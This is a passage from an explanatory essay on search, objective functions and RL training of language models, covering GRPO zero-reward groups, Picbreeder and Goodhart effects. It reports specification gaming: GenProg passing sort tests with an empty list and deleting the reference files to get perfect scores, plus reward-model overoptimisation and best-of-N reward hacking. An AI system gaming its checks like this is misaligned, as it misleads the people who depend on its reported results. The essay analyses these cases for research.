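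Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they rigged the result by picking a function that useful simpler functions could build up to. They reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. An engineer can't give the same reply, because somebody has to find the simpler functions and decide to reward them. Rewards added as guidance can also change which candidate scores best. Still, the 36 arrangements suggest that the list of simpler functions doesn't have to be complete.

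### Groups of answers with identical rewards

Language-model training has the same problem, in an easily calculated form. A language model writes an answer by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then changes the model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely.

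GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model write a group of $G$ answers to each question, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and compares the answers within that group. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that each answer gets an "advantage".

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If one answer out of 16 is right, it gets an advantage of about 3.9 and the others get about −0.26 each. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all 16 are right, but then the model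 has less to learn.

If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the share of groups that contain both right and wrong answers is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

With $G=16$ and $p=0.5$, nearly every group carries a signal. With $p=0.01$, only 15% of groups do, and with $p=0.001$, only 1.6%. As with the variant that predicts disease 51% of the time, the function has a slope, because a small change in the weights causes a small change in $p$. But training can't measure that slope unless at least one sampled answer is correct.

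*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a training checkpoint's performance and its share of groups in which every answer was wrong. This is weak evidence that the missing signal causes poor performance, because a weaker model would produce more all-wrong groups anyway.

One remedy is to stop comparing answers with the group's mean. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, so when a whole group is wrong, the update still makes those answers less likely. The paper proves that, on average, this raises the chance of at least one success in $G$ attempts. But the average effect depends on the slope of $p$, which shrinks along with $p$. On a question the model almost never gets right, the update mostly discourages 16 wrong answers out of an enormous number. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another algorithm,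 DAPO, which detects groups with identical rewards and samples replacements. This wastes less of each update, but the replacements come mostly from questions the model already answers correctly some of the time.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried four training methods on a puzzle that their model never solved. The puzzle is a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model has to write out the path from the centre to a given end. All four failed. Two of them should have supplied a denser signal by estimating how much each step of an answer raised the chance of finishing correctly, but when no continuation finishes correctly, every estimate is zero. When the researchers used a stronger model to make the estimates for one of these methods, about half of the steps got non-zero values. Training still failed, and the answers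 often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

Making half of the training puzzles easier, with five branches of five nodes, worked without any change to the algorithm. Very easy puzzles didn't help. When the easy half had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and stop, and when the branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without backtracking. Mixing all the sizes worked, so the researchers didn't have to know beforehand which size would help, much as in Avida. They tested only one small model (1.5 billion parameters) on one kind of puzzle.

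### Problems the base model never solves

If groups in which every attempt is wrong contribute nothing, the training should make the base model (the model before this kind of training) more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally, and do little for the rest. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. They measure pass@$k$, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 estimates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

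*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed few attempts at each, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts per problem. In a longer training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while the share of them solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 67.2% to 64.3%.

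The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those 20. A right answer in mathematics can be a lucky guess, so the researchers also read the reasoning behind the rarest successes and found at least one sound solution for most of those problems.

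The decline is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. In a comparison of six algorithms on held-out problems, three scored very slightly above the base model at $k=256$. The study used open models and the training methods of early 2025, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could produce a model that scores above the base model. Generating 32 answers per question instead of 8 improved pass@128 a little, as expected if more groups then contain a correct answer, but the base model still scored higher.

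A model may still be able to solve a problem that it "never solves" in 256 attempts. If its success rate is 0.001, it fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time. A list of problems unsolved in 256 attempts therefore includes some on which training would occasionally get a signal.

Zero advantages can explain why a model doesn't learn to solve new problems, but not why it loses the ability to solve old ones, since an update of zero changes nothing. The losses must come from updates on other problems, which alter the same weights. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) traces them, on a puzzle called Countdown, to the first steps of an answer. After training, the model rarely begins some solution routes that it can still complete if given the first steps. Blending some of the trained weights with those of the base model recovered up to 38% of the lost range of solutions without reducing pass@1.

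The clearest counter-evidence comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which used a newly invented programming language so that no model could have seen solutions before. On one family of problems, the base model solved nothing in 128 attempts, and training with a pass/fail reward did not help. Rewarding the fraction of test cases that a program passed helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with almost no fully correct programs. When training started with this reward and then switched to pass/fail, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Each step sampled 16 programs for each of 48 problems, so even at a success rate of 0.1%, about half of the steps would include a correct program.

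This result refutes the strong claim that reinforcement learning can't teach a model to do anything its base model couldn't. It also supports the explanation that training failed because the advantages were zero, since the pass/fail reward failed on its own but worked once the warm-up had produced occasional successes.

Other researchers have used a teacher to get past the flat region. Cai and colleagues sampled each model 256 times per problem, chose 20 problems near or just beyond its limit, and trained it briefly on worked solutions to them before continuing with GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) also reports gains in pass@$k$ up to $k=256$ from a teacher-guided curriculum. These experiments don't show that training with a pass/fail reward alone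 can find such solutions, because the new information came at least partly from the teacher.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The researchers trained a small image classifier mostly on a few common classes, then continued with GRPO on the rare ones. Pass@$k$ rose at first and later fell because the classifier was forgetting the common classes. They argue that language models behave similarly. In their account, training on hard problems extends what a model can solve, but in mathematics, where the base model is already good, forgetting easier problems can cancel the gain. In an unfamiliar domain like Sun's invented language, the model has little to forget, so less of the gain is lost.

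If pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts, hardly changes during training, the model could have learned nothing new, or it could have learned to solve ten hard problems and become unable to solve ten easy ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model didn't, as well as the final score.

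## Stepping stones that do not resemble the goal

A designer who wants more guidance than a pass/fail test gives usually scores candidates by how closely they resemble the goal. City-block distance does this for a robot in a maze, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison does it for a picture. But selection can then discard a good parent because its rivals currently look more like the goal, as with the half-skilled robot in the small maze.

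Suppose the target is a white vertical line on a black background, and the line covers 10% of the picture. An entirely black picture gets 10% of its pixels wrong. A picture with the right line shifted sideways by its own width gets 20% wrong, because both the area where the line should be and the area where it was drawn are the wrong colour. Selection by resemblance therefore keeps the black picture, which has no line to move. It discards the shifted line, although changing one number in the program that drew it might be enough to correct it.

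A score that tolerated small shifts would fix this case, but it wouldn't help with an ancestor that looks nothing like the target. Much of the evidence that such ancestors matter comes from the website Picbreeder.

### Breeding pictures without a target

Picbreeder opened in 2008 and closed around 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the ones they liked, and the program made 15 new ones by mutating and crossing the chosen ones. Visitors could publish a picture once they were satisfied, and anyone else could then go on breeding from it, which was called "branching" (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, *Picbreeder*, 2011). People usually tire of this kind of breeding after 10 to 20 generations, so branching allowed a line of descent to continue after one person had stopped. By 2011, users had published over 7,000 pictures from more than 140,000 generations.

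*The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) points out that the site had no overall goal or target image, although some users had a picture in mind. Secretan and colleagues wanted it to collect pictures that at least one person found interesting.

A small network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, draws each picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's brightness. Running it once for every pixel gives the whole picture. Its nodes compute simple functions such as a sine wave, which produces repeating stripes, or a bell curve, which is symmetric about its centre and so produces a mirror image. NEAT, the evolutionary algorithm behind the site, starts with very small networks and lets mutations add nodes and connections. Nodes added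 after a bell curve can inherit its symmetry, so an early choice may shape many later pictures.

The site's best-known picture is the Skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, traced its ancestry back through 74 generations and found pictures that resemble a crescent, a donut and a dish. Users kept these because they liked them. Someone trying to breed a skull would have had no reason to choose a dish. A single user bred another picture, the Eye, in 12 generations, and nothing in the first seven or so looks like an eye.

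In slides for a 2014 workshop, Stanley tells a similar story about a car he bred from another user's picture of an alien face. He wouldn't have bred the alien himself, so he depended on someone else wanting it. He concludes that "you can only find things by not looking for them".

### Turning the pictures into targets

If Stanley is right, the same algorithm should have trouble finding the Skull once someone tells it to. Woolley and Stanley tested this by making six Picbreeder pictures into targets. They kept Picbreeder's networks and mutations, and replaced the user with a score for how well a candidate matched the target. The score compares the brightness of each pixel, at 128 by 128 pixels, and the differences between neighbouring pixels. If $c_i$ is one of these $n$ features in the candidate and $t_i$ is the same feature in the target, the fitness is

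$$f=1-\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-e^{-5|c_i-t_i|}\right)\right)^{2}.$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and a run succeeded if it scored above 0.75. Woolley and Stanley say this threshold corresponds to an average error of 5.75%, but that figure is correct only if the formula's square is left out. Under the printed formula, a picture whose features were all off by nearly 14% would succeed. Either the threshold was more lenient than they thought, or the program used a slightly different formula.

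Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation, so a run could try up to 4.5 million pictures. The Skull's line of descent on Picbreeder took 74 generations of 15 pictures each, or 1,110 pictures. The table compares the original pictures with averages over the successful runs. It lists each network's size as the number of functions followed by the number of connections.

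| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Network on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Generations with a target | Network with a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 6 / 5 | 14 | 3,774 | 19.5 / 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 / 7 | 11 | 3,500 | 20.3 / 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 10 / 16 | 1 | 4,840 | 18 / 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 9 / 12 | 0 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 25 / 75 | 0 | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 23 / 57 | 0 | – | – |

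Woolley and Stanley conclude that, for complicated pictures, scoring by resemblance discards the ancestors that lead to the target. They argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would only make this worse, since it would penalise the Eye's early ancestors more heavily. For simple pictures, they conclude that the search reaches the target, but by patching one part of the picture at a time. Each patch raises the score and adds a little more network, so the result is a hodgepodge instead of a network that uses a general principle such as symmetry.

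The numbers fit this explanation less well than the headline result suggests. The Simple picture came from the first generation, a random network with five connections, so it had no ancestors that selection by score could discard. Six of the 20 runs still failed to match it. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct network structure and left only the five weights to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, with a median of 135 generations. Letting the network grow seems itself to have made the search harder. The Warp also fits the explanation poorly, because no run reached it even though users did so in five generations and its network is smaller than the Eye's.

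The networks may also have become oversized because mutations added structure over thousands of generations, regardless of the target. Woolley and Stanley show the final networks from ten runs for each target. Those for the Skull average about 26 connections and those for the Simple picture about 23, although the originals had 57 and 5. The search produced networks of similar size whatever the target. Runs of the same length with random selection would show how much of the growth the target caused.

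### What else changed

Woolley and Stanley argue that the algorithm did not cause the failure, because it had already produced these pictures. But people were choosing the parents then, and the experiment both removed the people and added a target. It also raised the population from 15 to 150 and used NEAT's grouping of similar networks into species. On Picbreeder, the fitness sharing that normally goes with this grouping has no effect, because users choose the parents directly.

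Removing the human users probably matters more than these settings. Users recognise faces, notice symmetry, and can tell when a blob is about to become something. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, acknowledge that the interpretation of their earlier result has been controversial, and they credit people with a special talent for spotting promising ancestors. In their new experiment, a person chose which maze robots to develop further, and automated search did the rest. This solved deceptive mazes three to four times faster than novelty search, which rewards robots for behaving in new ways.

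Woolley and Stanley replied in 2011 that users who come to Picbreeder wanting a particular picture often get frustrated, and that they consider it virtually impossible even for a person to breed the Skull again from scratch. If so, human judgement isn't enough once there is a target. But they base this on experience with the site, not on a trial comparing users who breed towards the Skull with users who breed freely.

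The targets were also pictures that users had already found. The figure of 74 generations covers only the Skull's own ancestors. The whole site had gone through 140,000 generations by 2011, about 2.1 million pictures at 15 each, and nobody knew beforehand that there would be a skull among them. Similarly, a lottery winner asked to win again with the same numbers would almost certainly fail, but not because wanting to win is a handicap. To show that a target does harm, we would need to compare the chances of reaching the Skull with and without a target, and a second Picbreeder would be unlikely to find the same picture either.

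Woolley and Stanley accept that NEAT found the Skull once and has shown no tendency to find it again. They think the result that needs explaining is the steady supply of recognisable pictures, such as the car, dolphin, apple and penguin. This is a good defence of Picbreeder, but it changes the question from reaching a given goal to finding something worth having. A designer who needs a robot to leave a maze has a given goal, and finding something else of value does not meet it.

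Later work suggests that objective-based search did poorly in 2011 at least partly because it discarded unusual candidates, and not only because it had a target. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, repeated the challenge with an algorithm that stores many good but different candidates. The users' pictures were still the targets, and the algorithm matched them far better than objective-based search did. The size of the advantage is harder to judge, because the comparison was with a search on a single similarity score. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) notes that few studies of this kind compare against a multi-objective search.

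### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues did reach the Skull by matching its pixels. They used gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which calculates how each weight affects the error and adjusts all the weights together. They first rearranged the evolved Skull network into regular layers without changing what it computes, then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it to reproduce the picture. The copy looks identical to the original. The same training failed on the irregular network that NEAT had evolved.

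Resemblance can therefore guide a search to the Skull. As with the trap function, how hard the task is depends on the encoding and the moves the search can make. Gradient descent had some help, since the layout it used came from a network that could already draw the picture.

Kumar and colleagues were mainly interested in the copy's internal representation. They call a representation fractured if it stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if parts that should be independent affect one another. For example, a network that draws the left and right halves of a skull separately has a fractured representation. The representation is entangled if changing the jaw also distorts an eye socket.

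We can check this by eye in a CPPN, because each node produces a value for every pixel and those values form a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate nodes correspond to the skull's outline and to features such as the eyes and mouth. The pictures in the trained copy are patchy, with no clear symmetry until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while every such change in the copy distorts the picture meaninglessly. The researchers selected the examples they printed, but they published the full set. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images and when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

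This is better evidence about representation than the network sizes from 2011, since it shows how the networks are organised. But it doesn't isolate the effect of having a target, because the methods differed in other ways too. On Picbreeder, people chose the parents and NEAT built up the network from a few nodes, whereas gradient descent adjusted the weights of a large network of fixed shape. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always produces fractured networks, and they expect evolution towards a single fixed target to produce them too. Nobody could check this prediction for the Skull in the 2011 networks, because none of those runs reached it.

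They also suggest that large language models may be fractured internally. For example, GPT-3's success at simple addition depended on what kind of objects it was adding. They concede that such signs become subtle or disappear in larger models, but argue that the internal disorder could remain. The skull example shows that this is possible, since two networks with the same output differ internally, but it can't show how common it is in language models.

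### A vision-language model as the breeder

If Picbreeder's success depended on people, replacing them without adding a target should change the results. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of the site in which a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, replaced the users. The researchers mostly used Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model saw 100 pictures from the shared archive and either branched from one of them or started from scratch. It chose parents from 15 candidates in each of 20 generations, then titled and published a picture. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated each setting six times.

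Three scores measured how closely the archive came to depicting 1,824 everyday nouns, how varied its pictures were, and how varied a model's one-sentence captions for those pictures were. Higher is better on all three.

| Who chose the parents | Match to nouns | Variety of pictures | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| The model, standard setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
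| The model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

In the standard setting, the model's pictures showed recognisable things more often than pictures from random breeding did, but they were hardly more varied. The archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same fox or fishbone. When the model could see its previous ten steps, several runs filled up with soda-can lids. On the project's web page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, every picture on the leaderboard of one such run is a can lid with the top rating of 5. Even without a target, a selector that keeps returning to its favourites will narrow the search much as a target would.

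Replacing a quarter of the model's choices of parents with random ones increased the variety and left the match to nouns about the same. The best results came from giving the model a different personality in each session, drawn from a list of 1,000. By these measures, the resulting archive comes close to the human one, and its captions are slightly more varied. But between 10% and 20% of the pictures in the archives made with many personalities were busy, uninterpretable patterns, which Earle and colleagues compare to images designed to fool a classifier, so the measures probably overstate the model's performance.

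Two lineages that end in a car offer a small test of the claim that stepping stones do not resemble the goal. In the human archive, the published ancestors go from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. The model's lineage went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car. Most of the model's ancestors were already car parts, although nobody had asked for a car. Two lineages are weak evidence, but they suggest that how closely an ancestor resembles its descendant depends on who is choosing.

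The project page also covers a skull that the model bred. When one weight changes, the picture remains skull-like and varies fairly smoothly, but no weight cleanly controls the mouth or an eye. Its network is therefore less tidy than that of the human-bred Skull but tidier than the trained copy. Since no person selected its ancestors, human taste can't be the only reason evolved networks are tidier than trained ones. NEAT builds up from small networks, which may be another reason.

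### Ambitious goals and modest ones

Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), extend the argument from pictures and robots to science, education and invention. They do not object to modest goals. According to the extracts from the book in FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a goal is modest if it is only one stepping stone away. An ambitious goal is many stones away, and they compare pursuing it to crossing a misty lake where only the nearest stones are visible. Measuring progress towards the goal then becomes a "false compass".

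Stanley and Lehman's main example is the computer. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for other purposes, and someone thinking only about computation would have had no reason to work on them. They generalise this into a hypothesis: "Almost no prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind." The slides of a 2019 tutorial at ICML, a machine-learning conference, contain a more cautious hypothesis, that search centred on diversity "might be necessary" for the field's most ambitious goals.

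The vacuum tube example is flawed because it starts from a successful invention and traces its history backwards. Many of an invention's prerequisites, such as the glass and copper wire in a computer, are older than the idea of the invention, so nobody made them with it in mind. This doesn't show that the people who set out to build a computer, once tubes existed, would have done better without that goal. Such stories also omit everyone who followed their curiosity and found nothing. Bent Flyvbjerg similarly argues in *How Big Things Get Done* that we remember the few large projects that succeeded with little planning and forget the many that failed.

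Picbreeder is partly a reply to this objection, because the site stored the ancestry of all its published pictures, including the ones nobody cared about. In *A Review of “Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned”*, a reviewer for the software company Atomic Object complains that the book relies too heavily on Picbreeder. Complete records at least let researchers count cases instead of choosing examples. *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026) does this for evolved sounds, which a classifier sorts into classes. Of the new best sounds in a class, 63.2% descended from the best sound of a different class, compared with 17.9% in an earlier study. Ancestors from other classes are evidently common, but the rate varies greatly between systems. With many classes, a large share of parents would come from a different class by chance.

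Planned successes are a more direct challenge, and the Moon landings are the usual example. The economist Mariana Mazzucato wants governments to apply Apollo's methods to other large problems, and John Kay's *Book Review* (2021) summarises her case. kingcnut's *Review Essay* (2026) gives the reply that follows from the book. By the 1960s, engineers could break much of the Moon programme down into engineering problems, whereas in 1865 the best Jules Verne could suggest, not entirely seriously, was a giant cannon. On this view, Apollo was large and expensive but not ambitious in the book's sense. This reply works for the last stage of development but less well for the earlier ones, because Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun were building rockets with space travel in mind decades before Apollo.

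The reply also shows why the thesis is hard to test. If a goal counts as modest whenever people can see the steps to it, then reaching it by plan is evidence that it was modest and failing is evidence that it was ambitious, so no outcome could count against the thesis. Defining deception as whatever defeats a reasonable search creates the same problem. To avoid it, someone would have to rate how ambitious a set of goals was before anyone pursued them, then compare the results of planned and unplanned efforts. This is difficult for inventions, because an effort without a goal has no agreed point at which it has failed.

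Mazes are a convenient test because a researcher can set their difficulty in advance. Stanley and Lehman report that across hundreds of randomly generated mazes, searches that scored a robot by its distance to the exit failed more often as the mazes became more complicated. Searches that ignored the exit and rewarded new behaviour kept working in more complicated mazes, but eventually failed too. They conclude that no method can reliably reach a particular ambitious target, and that we should look for whatever valuable things turn up on the way. For someone who still needs the robot to get out, the useful result is that rewarding new behaviour can solve some mazes that are too complicated for a search scored by distance.

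## When the best score is not the goal

A better search might still get a robot out from behind a wall, because the exit has the best distance score. When the objective function is misspecified, the best-scoring candidate doesn't achieve the goal, so a better search can produce a worse result.

### Creatures that fall instead of walking

Evolutionary computation researchers have known about such failures for decades, mostly through stories they tell each other. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes drawn from 90 submissions, many about misspecified fitness functions.

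In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small networks that moved their joints. He wanted them to travel over land, so he scored each one by its average speed across the ground during ten simulated seconds. His first attempts produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some with a somersault that carried them further. When a ten-metre tower topples, its middle moves about five metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second over the ten seconds, and a taller tower scores higher. A creature that had just begun to shuffle could hardly match that speed. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

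Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, and occasionally a tall tower that stood still. He then scored them by the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a tower could no longer score well by standing still. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better, but they weren't jumping either. They were long, thin poles with a heavy head. Each pole kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block being measured, up into the air.

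GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores a candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one experiment, the goal was to fix a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score compared a candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then got a perfect score because of how the researchers had written the comparison.

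People who work with these systems chose the stories because they were surprising, so the stories show that misspecification happens but not how often. Lehman and colleagues think it is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. The stories also show why misspecification is hard to notice beforehand. Krcah's first score seemed to work while his search found only small jumpers. The numbers from his second score looked like a breakthrough, and he learned what was wrong with it by watching the creatures.

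Correcting the function can take several rounds, because each correction excludes only the false solutions already seen. GenProg's researchers eventually got properly repaired programs. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, but the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, the next search produced a result that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. A reward that a designer adds for guidance can also create a new false solution, as when a simulated bicycle earned reward by riding in circles.

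### How much of a high score is real

Most objective functions are less obviously wrong than Krcah's. They agree with the goal fairly well and have some error. Suppose a candidate's true value is $V$, the error is $X$, and the search sees only the score $U = V + X$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true value of a candidate that scores $v$ is

$$E[V \mid U=v] = v\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2},$$

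where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ are the variances of the true value and the error. If the variances are equal, a candidate with a score of 4 has an expected true value of 2. This is easy to see without the formula. The two parts of the score have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of any total.

The candidate with the best score therefore tends to be overrated, and a longer search widens the gap between its score and its true value. With both variances equal to 1, the highest-scoring of ten random candidates has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. With a thousand candidates, these averages are 4.6 and 2.3, and with a million they are 6.9 and 3.4. Because the true value also keeps rising, ordinary, independent error is no reason to stop searching.

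This changes if the errors are occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. In both columns of the table, the true value is normal with variance 1 and the error has variance 3. In the heavy-tailed column, the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Expected true value with normal error | Expected true value with heavy-tailed error |
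|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

The kind of error hardly matters at a score of 4. At a score of 20, a candidate is very good if errors are normal, but barely better than a random candidate if they are heavy-tailed. With normal errors, a score of 20 most likely comes from a high true value combined with a large error. With heavy tails, it is far more likely to come from a single huge error, which can happen to a mediocre candidate as easily as to a good one.

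In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results. If the true value has no upper limit, and the error is independent of it and has sufficiently light tails, the expected true value grows without limit as the score rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has much lighter tails, the expected true value falls back to the average of all candidates. The title refers to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

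Developers often train language models on the scores of a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like an answer. To limit the damage from the reward model's errors, they subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the original. With heavy-tailed errors, this penalty may not help. Suppose the reward model gives a worthless answer a score of a million, and the original model writes that answer once in a billion times. If training raises that to once in 10,000, the average reward goes up by 100, even though the other 9,999 answers are no better than before. The divergence is about $\alpha\ln(\alpha/q)$, where $q$ is the old probability and $\alpha$ the new one, which is only about 0.001 here.

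Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy-tailed errors. The scores from the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, and a program that searched for high-scoring text didn't find any extreme scores. But Gao and colleagues had shown in 2023 that the true quality of answers can fall when training pushes a reward model's score too far. Light-tailed errors can't cause this if they are independent of the true value, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on that value.

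The paper gives an example in which dependence between the error and the true value does damage even without heavy tails. The true value is normal with variance 1. The score is exact for candidates whose true value is above 1 or below −1, but for middling candidates, those in between, it includes a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every true value, so the score looks fair. But a very high score is much more likely to come from a middling candidate with a lucky error than from an excellent one. The paper gives the expected true value at extreme scores as 0. It actually approaches 1, because the better middling candidates need slightly less luck, but selecting for ever higher scores still yields middling candidates.

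### Right answers that lose to wrong ones

A search can find a solution that achieves the goal and then discard it. If one of Krcah's creatures had learned to jump twice as high as the others, it would have scored far below the somersaulting poles, so selection would have favoured the poles. This differs from getting stuck at a local optimum, where the search never reaches the good solution. Larger populations and better mutations won't help. The designer may never notice the problem unless they have a good solution of their own to score for comparison.

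*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains when the best score misses the goal in best-of-N, one of the simplest search methods. A language model writes $n$ answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. That answer is correct only if the best-scoring right answer scores higher than the best-scoring wrong one.

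Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with $n$ and then falls towards zero. With few answers, the averages decide which kind wins. With many, the extremes do, and most of the extremes are wrong answers. The top scores of the two kinds draw level at roughly

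$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If the scores of right answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, the formula gives about 7. The approximation is poor for such small numbers, and the average top scores are actually equal at about 27 answers of each kind. But the result depends heavily on the spread. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, the formula gives about 3,000.

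Meanwhile, the chance that at least one of the $n$ answers is right keeps rising. A user who samples 10,000 answers may receive a wrong one even when hundreds are correct.

One remedy is to search less. Yano and colleagues propose estimating $n^\star$ from the scores and stopping there. Because the answers haven't been marked right or wrong, their method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the right answers. This assumption fails on questions where the reward model gives wrong answers higher scores on average. Another remedy is to pick an answer at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidate actions. This weighted draw helped modestly, but no single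 setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations.

Overfitting discards the right solution in the same way. In the earlier example, people get the disease if they carry exactly one of the variants A and B. If 10% of the diagnoses in the data are wrong, this correct rule agrees with only about 900 of 1,000 training records. A program can score higher by adding exceptions to the rule. With 998 other variants to choose from, it can easily find a combination of about ten that only one misdiagnosed person has, and an exception for that combination raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. About a hundred such exceptions raise accuracy to 100%, about ten points higher than the correct rule achieves.

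The exceptions make the model less accurate for new patients. When a new patient matches one, the exception agrees with the recorded diagnosis 10% of the time, while the original rule would agree 90% of the time. The editorial *To know the objective is not (necessarily) to know the objective function* points out that with noisy data, people may not know beforehand what accuracy is achievable. Someone who knew that 10% of the diagnoses were wrong would distrust a score of 100%, but people usually don't know the error rate, so they see a perfect score as a success.

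Testing the model on records it wasn't trained on exposes this kind of overfitting, because the new records contain different mistakes. But if the same doctors misdiagnose the same kind of patient in both sets, the wrong model will score better on the new records too.

### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

In a real project, the true value is unknown, so it is hard to tell whether a rising score reflects real improvement. Researchers therefore train a model against a judge that is easy to run and periodically check the model's answers with better judges that are not used in training.

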